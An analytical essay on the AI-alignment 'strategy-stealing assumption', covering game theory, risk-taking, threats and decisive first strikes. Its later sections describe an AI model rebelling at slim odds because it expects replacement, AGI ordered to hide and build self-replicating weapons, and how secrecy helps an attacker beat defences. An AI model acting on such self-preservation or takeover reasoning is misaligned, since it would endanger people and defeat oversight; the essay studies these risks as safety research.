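# Strategies that aligned AI cannot copy: recklessness, threats and the destruction of shared resources

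## What is the strategy-stealing assumption, and where do values break it?

The strategy-stealing assumption comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want. It concerns a future in which some powerful AI systems act for humans while others pursue goals that conflict with those of most people. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain lasting influence, a similar-sized group of humans with aligned AI could do too. If that is right, people need to hold most of the resources and keep pace with unaligned AI, but they don't need to be cleverer than it.

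Some ways of gaining influence, however, involve harms or risks that most people refuse to accept. A strategy may risk killing everyone, or rest on a threat to do so. It may use up something that everyone depends on, or require fraud or cruelty. These are value-dependent strategies, open only to actors who are willing to accept such harms or risks. An aligned AI might know how to carry one out and still hold back, because the people it works for would not want it done.

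### The 99% and the 1%

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) supposes that humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. One might then hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources end up serving human purposes. We can divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and equally good at gaining more. Since the hundred competitors differ only in what they want, each should expect 1% of the final influence, and the humans together should expect 99%.

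That argument depends on both sides being "equally good at gaining more", which Christiano made into an explicit assumption. Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similar-sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power whose final use can be decided later. Humans need that flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips (the field's stock example of an alien goal) already knows what it wants, but it still needs money, computers and land like anyone else. Christiano points out that an aligned AI can make the same investments and put the money in a different bank account.

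He takes this seriously because he thinks two things determine the far future: which outcomes are physically possible, and how much weight each set of preferences carries. Present decisions barely affect the first. They might bring space colonisation forward by decades, but the astronomical events that matter take millions of millennia. Our decisions therefore matter mainly through the second, which is relative, so one party's gain is another's loss. He adds in parentheses that our decisions could also matter by causing extinction, and much of the trouble with value-dependent strategies comes from that exception.

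He also sees limits even in ordinary politics. People can gain by favouring others who share their values. A majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but a minority can't copy it from a majority. In a parliament with obscure rules, some manoeuvres may favour one set of values in a way that nobody else can reproduce, and the majority's only recourse may be to set up a different parliament.

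"Stealing" a strategy here means using one that an opponent could have used. The word misleads people because it suggests watching the opponent and copying them, which isn't required. The term comes from combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games such as Go, where it names a short proof that in certain symmetric games the second player cannot have a guaranteed win. If she had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then play her strategy himself, as if he were second. Provided an extra move never hurts, both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible.

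Christiano means the same thing. Replying to Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the idea, in the comments, he said that the aligned AI uses whatever procedure its rival would have used to find a strategy, rather than observing the rival and imitating it. (Dai suggested "strategy matching" as a better name.) Christiano's reply answers the common objection that copying a surprise attack is useless once the attack has landed, because the assumption requires only that the humans had an equally good option to begin with.

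### Taylor's theorem

Christiano took the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor, who had proved a version of it for what she called unit-sum games. In these games, each player picks an action, and the actions and an unknown fact about the world determine each player's share of a prize. No share is negative and the shares always add up to 1, so nobody can add to the prize or destroy any of it. The game is symmetric if any two players who swap actions also swap shares.

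Taylor's Theorem 2 concerns a coalition that holds at least a fraction (k−1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1. Given the other side's policy, such a coalition has a policy of its own that secures an expected share of at least (k−1)/k, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. Take k = 100, with 99 players in the coalition and one outsider. The proof is then short:

1. The outsider chooses its action by some method, possibly a random one, such as "action A with probability 70%, action B with probability 30%".
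2. Each of the 99 coalition members adopts the same method and rolls its own dice.
3. All 100 players are now doing the same thing independently. Swapping the outsider with any member would change nothing, so all 100 have the same expected share.
4. The shares add up to 1. Each player therefore expects 1/100, and the coalition expects 99/100.

If two of 200 players are outside the coalition, the other 198 split into 99 pairs, and each pair acts as the outside pair does. Members need to coordinate only within their pairs, so the majority doesn't have to be better organised than its opponents, but it does have to know how they choose their actions. Real competitors also start from different positions, so an "action" in the theorem has to stand for something like a way of turning one's own situation into resources. Taylor left open how to infer that method from a rival's behaviour and apply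 it in a different situation.

A minority has no comparable protection. Taylor constructed a game in which each player names a number and only those who name the most popular one share a prize. With a thousand numbers to choose from, a majority can secretly agree on one at random, leaving each outsider a one-in-a-thousand chance of a share.

A majority can also lose, even when the game is symmetric and zero-sum (one side's winnings are the other's losses). Suppose five players each choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays 1, and the smaller group divides the money; if all five match, nobody pays. Two allies can beat the other three by choosing different colours. If the three all choose blue, the ally on red collects 4, the ally on blue pays 1, and the three lose 3 in total. The three do best by splitting two and one, but they still lose half a unit in total, even if they see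 the allies' choices in advance.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 2. Adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by 5 makes the game unit-sum, and the three players then get exactly half the prize. Three-fifths of the players is more than 1/2 but less than 2/3, so the theorem guarantees them only one half. Two of the three can match the allied pair, but the third loses because it has no partner. This problem doesn't arise with 99 players against one, because no player is left over.

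### Two premises, and what breaks them

The proof needs symmetry in step 3 and a fixed total in step 4. The total is no longer fixed when there is a risk of shared ruin, a loss that falls even on those who refused the risk. Suppose some action raises a player's share but carries a 1% chance of destroying the whole prize. If the outsider alone takes it, the prize survives with probability 99%. If the other 99 copy it, and the risks are independent, the prize survives with probability 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Symmetry still holds, so the coalition still gets 99% of whatever is left. But although it copied the strategy successfully, its expected holding is now about 36% of the original prize.

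Threats also break the unit-sum premise, even if nobody carries them out. In Christiano's example, 1% of agents demand an even split of the world and threaten to destroy it otherwise. The other 99% can make the same threat, but it isn't credible because everyone knows they value the world. In a unit-sum game the original threat would be empty, because no move can reduce the total. Burning resources also reduces the total, but more slowly. An actor uses up part of what exists to get a larger share of the rest, and each rival that copies the tactic leaves even less to share.

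Scruples, by contrast, can leave the total unchanged but break the symmetry between the outsider and the coalition. If the outsider's method sometimes requires fraud and the coalition won't commit fraud, its members can't adopt that method, so step 2 fails. The outsider's gain may be small. If shares are proportional to effort and cheating doubles the effect of the outsider's effort, its share rises from 1% to 2 parts in 101, or just under 2%. But if it can repeatedly double its holdings relative to everyone else's, it passes half of the total in the seventh round.

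Much depends on whether an advantage of this kind repeats. Christiano considers an AI that starts with 1% of resources and puts all of them toward future influence, while humans put in a tenth of theirs and live on the rest. He says the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence; strict proportion gives 1 part in 10.9, or about 9%. He regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might recover, for instance by taxing savers. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a much bleaker result from a formal model in which an aligned AI gives humans resources that a misaligned AI would keep for its own goal. If AI systems grow in proportion to what they keep, the human share drops to a baseline level or lower whenever any AI with resources is insufficiently aligned. The two conclusions differ mainly because generosity slows the aligned side's growth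 in every period of the model, whereas Christiano counts the loss once.

An unaligned AI might seek out methods that its rivals find abhorrent. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Dai imagined an AI that gains resources by running programs capable of suffering, because decent competitors won't copy it. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure whether this was possible. A cruel method would have to work at least nearly as well as the best humane one, and nobody in the exchange gave an example.

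### Sorting the eleven failures

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. One reviewer complained that the list felt like a grab-bag, and Lukas Finnveden sorted all but two of the failures into three groups in a comment under the essay. Failures in the first group arise because some goals are easier than others to pursue or organise around. Those in the second arise because the real world is not zero-sum, so Taylor's argument doesn't carry over. Those in the third arise because humans want things besides flexible influence. Several failures belong to two groups.

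| Failure in Christiano's list | Source of the advantage | Finnveden's group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI alignment | Some goals are easier to build into AI | Easier goals |
| 2. Value drift over generations | Each generation replaces its parents' values | Unsorted |
| 3. Other alignment problems | Institutions pursue measurable goals more effectively | Easier goals |
| 4. Human fragility | Humans need health and ecosystems; machines may not | Easier goals; other wants |
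| 5. Persuasion as fragility | Manipulating a person redirects the AI that serves them | Easier goals; other wants |
| 6. Asymmetric persuasion | Simple ideologies may win converts more easily | Easier goals; other wants |
| 7. Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority can threaten destruction | Not zero-sum |
| 8. Recklessness | Some actors don't mind the risk of ruin | Not zero-sum |
| 9. Short-term unity and coordination | Simple values are easier to combine in one coalition | Easier goals |
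| 10. Simulations | Unclear | Unsorted |
| 11. Other preferences | Humans spend on the present and have scruples | Other wants |

Failures 7, 8 and 11 involve value-dependent strategies, as does the part of failure 4 in which an AI wrecks the ecosystems that humans live on. In each of these, the aligned coalition (humans together with the AI systems that act for them) has the means to do what its rival does but objects to the consequences. Failure 1 is different because people who can't build aligned AI lack the means. Failure 5 is a borderline case. People could protect themselves from manipulation by cutting off nearly all contact with one another, and most would refuse. But that strategy is a defence, and the attack works through persuasion, which raises separate problems.

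Finnveden interprets recklessness more broadly than Christiano does. Christiano has in mind actors who don't care whether the world survives, and he doubts that they add much to the danger. Finnveden adds small groups with fairly ordinary values. Avoiding extinction is a public good, because everyone benefits from it regardless of who contributes. A small group carries the full burden of its own caution but receives only a small share of the benefit, so it is tempted to leave the caution to larger groups. Because this temptation doesn't require strange values, it is harder to dismiss as a problem about exotic AI goals. Finnveden also includes actors that want other groups to have less and will reduce the total to achieve this.

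### Competition that one side likes

A contest can be destructive even when strategy-stealing works. In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two cases that people often confuse. In one, negative-sum competition, the contest leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. For example, two states build huge arsenals because each fears the other, though both would rather keep small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Each side can copy the other, and the copying leaves both worse off. The solution is coordination, which every party wants to succeed, however hard it is in practice.

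When strategy-stealing fails, at least one party doesn't want to conserve the resources everyone is competing for. Carlsmith's example is an actor that cares only about growing and consuming, which he calls a locust. In a race across space, burning a whole galaxy's resources might make a ship 1% faster to the next one. A paperclip maximiser would sign a treaty against this, since it wants the galaxies for paperclips. The locust would not sign, because it likes burning galaxies. A treaty therefore can't protect the side with better values, and Carlsmith concludes that somebody would have to prevent such actors from arising or limit their growth. He finds that prospect frightening too.

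The same act can therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on who commits it. A practical test is whether every party would accept an enforceable ban on the act that left existing shares unchanged. An actor can fail this test without enjoying destruction. A minority that can extract half the world with a threat may dread carrying it out and still reject the ban, because the ban would return its share to 1%. A gambler who dislikes ruin but profits from everyone else's caution may reject it too.

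Carlsmith admits that the locust is a slightly rigged example. For any set of values, it is possible to pick a rival value system that has an advantage over it, and an unaligned AI might also have scruples or care about things that are easily destroyed. How much the distinction matters in practice depends on which values future actors are likely to have, and there is very little evidence about that.

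### Is the assumption a useful default?

Christiano lists eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail and concludes that it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. He wants the assumption because it would give alignment researchers an easier goal. They could build AI that competes for flexible influence as well as unaligned AI does, instead of AI that understands and optimises everything humans value, and leave the deeper questions for later. He adds that a majority can also simply stop a minority rather than copy it.

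In a poll attached to the essay, 18 of 23 respondents put the probability that the approximation is good enough below 50%. The median answer was 28%, and Finnveden's was 21%. The respondents were few and self-selected, but most had thought about the question.

*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) argues that Taylor's theorems give the assumption little support outside their narrow setting and that making it true in practice is close to impossible, but it keeps the framework as an aid to intuition about competition. A commenter on that analysis went further and called the assumption "more-or-less totally false", yet praised the details of Christiano's essay and objected only to its conclusion. The two sides can therefore agree about nearly every individual failure and still disagree about what those failures together imply.

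Part of the disagreement is about the assumption's purpose. Dai complained that people conflate the claim that humans could match an unaligned AI's flexible influence with the claim that matching it would lead to a good outcome. The first could be true and the second false, for example if humans used their influence badly. Christiano said he had meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, of the form "if strategy-stealing holds, this AI design leads to an acceptable result".

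The more substantial disagreement is about whether the total is fixed. Defenders say that once alignment is solved, actors who care about the very long run are competing mostly for a fixed stock of matter and energy, with a few notable exceptions. Critics answer that technological races and wars are not zero-sum, and that the possibility of a destructive war gives an advantage to whoever is more willing to risk one. The critics are right about the theorem, whose guarantee no longer holds once the total can shrink. Whether treating the total as fixed is still a useful approximation depends on how large the exceptions are, which has to be worked out one strategy at a time.

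In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah thought that humans would probably keep at least 99% of resources if they started with 99%, had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves. He was less sure how the world would reach that starting point. He usually worries about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy the AI anyway, and in those he would expect the unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources.

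## When does taking more risk win more influence?

Recklessness is a willingness to accept a chance of ruin that others would refuse. Whether it wins influence depends mostly on who bears the loss. A trader who borrows heavily and goes bankrupt suffers private ruin, a loss that falls only on the actor who took the risk. If a laboratory's experiment starts a pandemic that kills everyone, the ruin is shared. A large aligned coalition can copy most gambles that risk private ruin, and may gain more from them than a reckless rival, but copying gambles that risk shared ruin adds to the danger.

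### Ten rounds of double or nothing

Suppose a cautious actor's resources grow by 10% a round. A reckless actor stakes everything in every round, doubling its holdings with probability 0.6 and losing them all otherwise. Its expected holdings grow by 20% a round, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. After ten rounds, the cautious actor has 2.6 times what it started with, while the reckless actor's expected multiple is 6.2. But the reckless actor must win all ten rounds to have anything left, and the probability of that is only 0.6% (0.6¹⁰).

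Of 1,000 reckless actors whose luck is independent, about six survive ten rounds. Each survivor is 1,024 times larger than at the start, and together they hold more than twice as much as 1,000 cautious actors would. Anyone who looked only at who was rich after round ten would conclude that recklessness is the better strategy, but ten more rounds would probably wipe out all six survivors.

| Rounds | Cautious actor's multiple | Reckless actor's expected multiple | Chance that a given reckless actor survives | Chance that any of 1,000 survives |
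|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.8% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| 15 | 4.2 | 15.4 | 0.05% | 37% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 38.3 | 0.004% | 4% |

The expected multiple keeps rising because the prize for an unbroken winning streak grows faster than the probability of one falls. But by round 20, there is a 96% chance that all thousand gamblers have lost everything.

Going all in again and again is also a poor plan for a lone gambler that cares about its share of the total, even if it doesn't mind ruin in itself, because a share can't exceed 100%. Suppose it starts with 1% of the world's resources and the other 99% grows by 10% a round. Ten straight wins would lift its share to about 80%, but the chance of that is only 0.6%. Its expected share after ten rounds is therefore about 0.5%, half of what it would have kept by being cautious. It would do better to stop early, since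 its expected share peaks at 1.3% after five rounds and is below 1% after eight.

### The Kelly rule

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out the fastest exponential rate at which a gambler with useful information can grow their money. The Kelly rule is to stake whatever fraction maximises the expected logarithm of one's wealth. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a gambler following the rule never stakes everything on a bet that might fail.

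For an even-money bet that wins with probability p, the Kelly fraction is 2p − 1, or 20% when p is 0.6. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online tutorial, uses these odds. A player who starts with $100 and bets $1 on each of 300 tosses can expect to win $60. If the player instead staked a fifth of the current total on each toss and won 60% of them, the $100 would become about $42,000.

In the ten-round example, whatever the actor doesn't stake can still grow by 10%, so gambling has a higher opportunity cost. The actor chooses the fraction f that maximises

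0.6 log(1.1 + 0.9f) + 0.4 log(1.1 − 1.1f),

which gives f = 1/9. A win then raises its holdings by 20% and a loss costs it about 2%. With six wins in ten it finishes with 2.7 times its starting resources, slightly ahead of the cautious actor and in no danger of ruin.

*Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* (Blume, 2011) describes a gambler who can place one bet a day for 50 days, each with a two-thirds chance of winning. Staking everything each day multiplies expected wealth by 1.77 million, but the chance of having anything left is less than two in a billion. Staking one-third of wealth each day, the Kelly stake, typically multiplies wealth by 17. The lectures also prove that, with probability 1, no other betting rule has a higher growth rate in the long run. The proof assumes that the gambler knows the odds and can keep betting indefinitely.

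### How a majority copies the gamble

The Kelly rule is for an actor who faces one bet at a time, but a coalition can place many bets at once. Suppose an aligned coalition divides into 1,000 subgroups, each stakes everything on its own independent bet, and they share the proceeds equally before the next round. Usually between 570 and 630 of them win, so the coalition grows by 14% to 26%. After 20 rounds it should have about 38 times its original resources. If 1,000 gamblers each kept and restaked their own winnings instead, all of them would almost certainly have nothing by then. The coalition can therefore take the same bets as reckless actors with a negligible risk of ruin.

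An unaligned actor could spread its stake in the same way, but its strategy would then no longer rely on a willingness to risk ruin, and cautious people could copy it.

Pooling requires the winners to share their gains. After one round, about 600 subgroups have doubled their holdings and 400 have nothing, and the 600 would be richer if they kept the money. Christiano, discussing how humans might combine their efforts, suggests that a coalition could divide what it produces fairly, or hold lotteries that concentrate influence in one winner. A lottery would help if a venture were too large for any one subgroup to attempt. He thinks such arrangements work much better among people who have fairly similar preferences, or who at least trust one another not to do something terrible with the prize.

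Pooling also works only if the subgroups' bets succeed or fail independently. If all 1,000 subgroups stake everything on the same technology and it has a 40% chance of failing, the coalition has a 40% chance of losing everything, however many subgroups it has. It can instead stake a ninth of its resources, as the Kelly rule recommends, but a rival that stakes everything and wins will end up with more.

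### Do markets favour risk-takers?

Economists have asked a similar question about investors who trade with one another but don't pool their winnings. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied which consumers keep a lasting share of an economy and which dwindle to nothing. In complete markets, where people can insure against or bet on any possible event, they found that survival depends only on people's beliefs and discount factors, not on their taste for risk. (A discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that someone gives to the next period relative to this one.)

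Blume's lectures reduce this to a formula for the simple case in which every period is an independent draw from the same probabilities. Each person has a survival index:

log(discount factor) − Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the true probability of each event, q is the probability the person assigns to it, and the sum runs over all events. The sum measures how wrong the person is. Anyone whose index is below the highest one vanishes in the long run. Someone who thinks a coin lands heads 70% of the time, when the truth is 60%, has the same handicap as an accurate person whose discount factor is about 2% lower.

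If two investors are equally patient and both know the odds, the bolder one has bigger ups and downs but no lasting advantage. When people trade to an efficient allocation, the ratio between the values that two of them put on one more unit of consumption changes only with their patience and beliefs. For these two investors the ratio stays constant, so neither's consumption can shrink to nothing while the other prospers.

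The result holds only if total resources stay between fixed limits and everyone is averse to risk, and especially averse to having nothing, so it doesn't cover the all-or-nothing gambler. Another of Blume's results does, for investors who always bet fixed fractions of their wealth. If an accurate bettor is also in the market, anyone who puts no money on an event that can happen eventually vanishes. But Blume and Easley found that attitudes to risk can affect survival when markets are incomplete. They later showed that their survival conditions were necessary but not sufficient. No market lets people insure against human extinction, so competition over AI differs from the complete-markets case in at least one important way.

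De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, modelled investors who misjudge how much returns vary. If these investors don't affect prices, they can earn higher expected returns than rational investors with similar risk aversion. They can also end up with a high share of all wealth with probability close to one, despite taking excessive risks and consuming more. This is possible because a rational investor may be more cautious than the Kelly rule recommends, giving up growth for safety. An investor who misjudges the risk can therefore end up closer to the fastest-growing portfolio.

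Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, dropped the assumption that mistaken traders don't affect prices. In their model, some traders overestimate the economy's growth by η times its variance. All traders have the same risk aversion, γ, which is 1 for a Kelly bettor. The optimists drive out the rational traders when η is between 0 and 2(γ − 1). More extreme optimists don't survive, and neither do pessimists. If everyone is a Kelly bettor, no mistaken traders survive. So moderate optimism can win, but only against traders who are too cautious to maximize the growth of their wealth. Unlike Blume and Easley's model, this one has no limits on total resources and no consumption before the final date.

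Blume objects that the 1991 result depends on having infinitely many traders. In his reconstruction, each trader bets on a separate coin, and the calculation follows the group's average wealth as though luck always evened out, so the risk-takers can win as a group. But with any finite number of traders, they lose if the betting goes on long enough, which is the same reversal as between rounds 10 and 20 above.

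Both calculations are correct on their own assumptions. Which one applies in practice depends on how many gamblers there are and how long they play. Suppose many small gamblers together start with 1% and face the odds in the ten-round example. On average, they need 53 rounds to overtake the cautious 99%. Unless they pool their winnings, there would have to be more than 500 billion of them before we could expect even one to last that long.

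### When only the winner gets anything

Gambling looks more promising in contests with a single prize, such as patent races. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, tested the old conjecture that these contests breed risk-takers. In their main model, an infinite population divides at random into small groups. Each player inherits its parent's choice of lottery, and the player with the highest result in each group produces all of that group's offspring.

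In one of Dekel and Scotchmer's examples, a safe option always yields 1, and a gamble yields 2.5 with probability one-third and 0.25 otherwise. Both average 1. When players compete in pairs, the safe player beats the gambler two times out of three, and safe players take over the population. In groups of five or more, gamblers win more than their share, since only one of them has to be lucky. Dekel and Scotchmer proved more generally that in large enough groups, selection favours the option with the best chance of producing the very highest results.

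The effect is weaker when the whole population competes in one contest. Risk-taking then reliably spreads if the population is large, mutations are rare, and the gamble can produce results that the safe option never can. If both options have the same best possible result and the same chance of reaching it, someone in a large population will almost always reach it with either option, so the gamble gives no advantage.

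A majority can copy these gambles too. In the example above, if one contestant gambles and the other 99 play safe, the gambler wins a third of the time. If all 100 gamble, each wins 1% of the time, so a coalition of 99 wins 99% of the time and only has to agree that the winner will share the prize. This works as long as failure hurts only the contestant who failed. That may not hold in races between AI developers.

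### When everyone shares the ruin

Suppose instead that a reckless method raises an actor's growth from 10% to 20% a round, but each use carries a 2% chance of destroying everything for everyone. If one actor with 1% of the world's resources uses it for ten rounds, the world has an 82% chance of surviving, in which case the actor holds 2.4% of what exists. The actor's expected share of the world rises from 1% to 1.9%, while everyone else's combined expected share falls from 99% to 80%. Others bear almost all of the expected loss, which creates the temptation that Finnveden described for small groups.

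As in the earlier one-round example, the risk to the world grows when others copy the method. If the other 99 used it too, with independent risks, the world's chance of surviving ten rounds would be about one in 600 million. Pooling can't help if the world doesn't survive, because there would be nothing left to share.

Christiano nevertheless regards recklessness as a minor problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Fewer people are trying to do so, but he thinks "not enough fewer to tip the balance". He gives no figures, but as an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 careless actors for every person who wants everyone dead, and that this person is 10,000 times as likely to cause extinction as any one careless actor. Deliberate killers would then pose ten times as much danger as careless actors, and eliminating carelessness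 would remove only about a tenth of the total. Christiano adds that the balance depends on the available technology and could change, and that he could easily be wrong even about today.

In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that this makes deliberate killers a separate problem, which Christiano's list omits. Some people want to end all life, for instance to eliminate suffering, and they could build AI with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. He thought their case was similar to recklessness and to human fragility but "maybe worth separating". Dai's point is good, but a greater danger from deliberate killers doesn't make careless people less dangerous, and we learn little from the argument about how much influence careless people gain while the world survives.

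The comparison between accident and intent also looks weakest in AI development. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory is unlikely to kill everyone unless somebody designed it to. But AI developers who meant no harm might produce a capable system with goals they didn't choose, and that system might work deliberately against the people in its way. The developers would have caused the disaster by accident, even though the system killed people intentionally. AI could also make deliberate destruction easier, as Dai's example suggests, but far more money and talent go into building capable AI than into trying to end the world.

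Christiano's estimates suggest that accidents with AI matter a great deal. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure includes lost potential short of extinction. He treats alignment as a separate failure from recklessness, so this estimate doesn't contradict his view of recklessness, but he also says that reckless actors can compound the danger from a particular technology. If hurried developers skipped precautions that would have halved the loss from misalignment, their haste would reduce the future's expected value by 5% to 10%.

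## Can one gamble end the competition?

The reckless gamblers in the ten-round example lost out because they had to keep betting. One successful bet would be enough if it gave the winner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead that lets its holder prevent all later competition. The holder could disarm its rivals, or control the computers they would need to catch up. An ordinary lead is much weaker, since the company with the best AI model this year may be in third place next year. A majority that hopes to outlast reckless rivals needs later rounds, so its strategy fails if one of those rivals gains a decisive advantage.

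### The size of the stake

Suppose an actor values outcomes in proportion to its final share of the world's resources, with ruin worth zero. It can keep its present share, s, or take a bet that gives it everything with probability p and nothing otherwise. The bet is worth p and refusing is worth s, so the actor gains by betting whenever p is greater than s. An actor with 1% should accept any chance of success above 1%, while an actor with 99% should bet only if the chance is above 99%.

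A holder of 1% of all resources and a holder of 99% may have equally ordinary aims and the same attitude to risk, but winning everything would multiply the small holder's resources by 100 and the large holder's by only about 1.01. Suppose the small holder can take a bet that has a 5% chance of giving it total control and otherwise kills everyone. The bet raises its expected share from 1% to 5% and cuts everyone else's from 99% to zero.

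Most people, though, would rather live in a world run by others than see it destroyed. Suppose an actor values resources held by others at a fraction v of what they would be worth in its own hands. Refusing the bet is then worth s + v(1 − s), and if failure means shared ruin, the chance of success p has to exceed that. When v is one-half, the holder of 1% needs a 50.5% chance of success. The holder of 99% becomes even more cautious and needs 99.5%.

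The result changes if failure costs the gambler its own share but leaves the world intact under its rivals. Losing is then worth v, so the actor should bet if

p + (1 − p)v > s + (1 − s)v,

which simplifies to p > s for any v below 1. Caring about the world therefore makes a small group much less willing to risk extinction, but no less willing to attempt a coup that would ruin only the plotters if it failed.

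| What the actor values, and what failure means | Chance of success that the holder of 1% needs | Chance that the holder of 99% needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own share; failure leaves it nothing | 1% | 99% |
| Others' resources at half the value of its own; failure kills everyone | 50.5% | 99.5% |
| Others' resources at half the value of its own; rivals take over after failure | 1% | 99% |
| The square root of its own share; failure leaves it nothing | 10% | 99.5% |

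The last row describes an actor for whom each extra unit of resources matters less than the one before. If owning 1% of the world gave it nine-tenths of the value of owning everything, it would need a 90% chance of winning to justify the gamble. Many people are probably more like this actor than like the proportional gambler, who values every extra unit equally. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible is closer to the proportional gambler.

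Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who modelled conflict between advanced AI systems, give a more general condition. An attacker compares the value of winning (W), of attacking and failing (F), and of not attacking (N). It attacks if its chance of success is greater than (N − F)/(W − F). If failing is no worse than not attacking, any chance is enough. Punishing failure lowers F, which raises the threshold, but only slowly if the attacker has a lot to gain. In the first row of the table, W is 100, N is 1 and F is 0, so the threshold is 1%. Lowering F to −1 raises it only to about 2%. To raise it to about 50%, F would have to be about −100, which makes failure as bad as total victory is good.

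A low N has the opposite effect. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025), an analysis of whether aligned AI could protect people from hostile AI, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on a model that expects its developers to replace it within months. Such a model can't wait until it is sure of winning, so it may rebel as soon as it has a slim chance of success. It has almost nothing to lose by trying, even if it currently runs on many computers.

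### Does the worst actor move first?

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) applies similar reasoning to people who control obedient AI. He supposes that developers solve alignment well enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. He expects them to make it follow their orders, partly because that looks easier than giving it good values and partly because people who run such projects like power.

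The first group to have an AGI could attempt a pivotal act, an action that stops anyone else from building one. If AI improves gradually, the group would have to use fairly conventional means, such as sabotaging rival projects' software and then monitoring everyone closely. This might fail or escalate into nuclear war. Herd originally guessed that the group would hold back. More and more people would then acquire AGIs that could improve themselves. Sooner or later, one of those people would order an AGI to hide, build factories that reproduce themselves, develop new weapons and attack.

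Herd compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma that many players play only once. Everyone might prefer peace, but whoever attacks first probably wins. He thinks the only long-term prize goes to "the most vicious" because more ethical people are more reluctant to risk mass destruction, so the worst actor tends to move first.

The number of players matters as well as their character. Herd notes that the nuclear standoff has lasted so far with only nine participants, and he thinks a handful of governments with AGI might survive for a while, though not indefinitely. If, for illustration, each owner had a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 9% with nine owners and 63% with a hundred.

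One commenter objected that Herd's premises conflict. If the first attack wins and prevents all later rivalry, it is a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be as difficult as Herd assumes. If they are too difficult, the attacker can't stop someone else from building a new AI that displaces it. Either way, decent people are no worse off than vicious ones.

Herd answered that a pivotal act can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, so decent people may put it off until it would be even bloodier. He also agreed that the same capabilities would allow a well-meaning group to act, but feared that the worst actor would be the one to use them.

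The commenter is right about what is possible, and Herd is right that willingness matters. But Herd's argument works only if a brutal method would succeed and no humane method would work nearly as well. Dai's example of an AI that profits from suffering had the same gap. A well-meaning group has its best chance early, while it has few rivals and milder methods may be enough. After the discussion, Herd revised his forecast to say that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even at some risk.

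The stake-size calculation helps explain why a majority might still wait. It has at most another 1% to win, so its main reason to strike is to avoid losing what it has. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of seizing everything, and nothing changes if the rival fails. If the majority sees no value in a world its rival controls, waiting is worth about 69% of total control. The majority should then strike first if its chance of success is above 69%, even if failure means ruin. If it values the rival's world half as much as its own, it needs a chance of about 85%. The more a majority prefers a world its rival controls to a ruined one, the longer it waits.

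The Soviet atomic project is a discouraging precedent for early prevention. Another commenter under Herd's essay pointed out that the United States didn't block the project before it produced a bomb, though doing so might have preserved the American monopoly. The commenter suggested that governments hold back because an attack could start a war and because they don't know how far a rival has got. The case also counts against Herd's expectation that somebody will attack, since the United States didn't use its monopoly to end the competition.

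### What a decisive gamble needs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the contest to three lengths of time. The leader needs some time to plan and carry out an attack, the follower needs some time to build a defence, and the follower starts later by some lag. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time.

In one example, the attack takes 100 units of time, the defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the defence is ready after 101 units and the attacker wins by one. If a shortage of resources makes both the attack and the defence take 50% longer but leaves the lag unchanged, the attack takes 150 units and the defence is ready after 126, so the attack fails. The model leaves out bargaining and repeated attacks, and it treats any completed defence as perfect.

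One gamble can end the competition only if offence is easier than defence, or if the attacker has a long enough head start to make up for the difference. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre argues that if defence is easier, building defences makes at least as much sense as attacking first. But he expects attackers to look for a technology that favours offence and that they can develop cheaply or quietly. It is therefore much less reassuring if defence is easier only on average across technologies.

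Secrecy works like a longer lag. If an attack takes 100 units of time and a defence takes 50, a defender who starts when the attacker does finishes at 50, but one who notices nothing for the first 60 units finishes at 110, which is too late. A growing lead also helps the attacker, because waiting strengthens its position, but a quick attack can succeed without one.

The attacker also has to prevent retaliation. If a few nuclear-armed submarines survive a first strike, the attacker may win and still lose most of what it wanted, which lowers W in the formula above. An AI that can rebuild from hidden factories and cares little about cities would lose less than a human government would.

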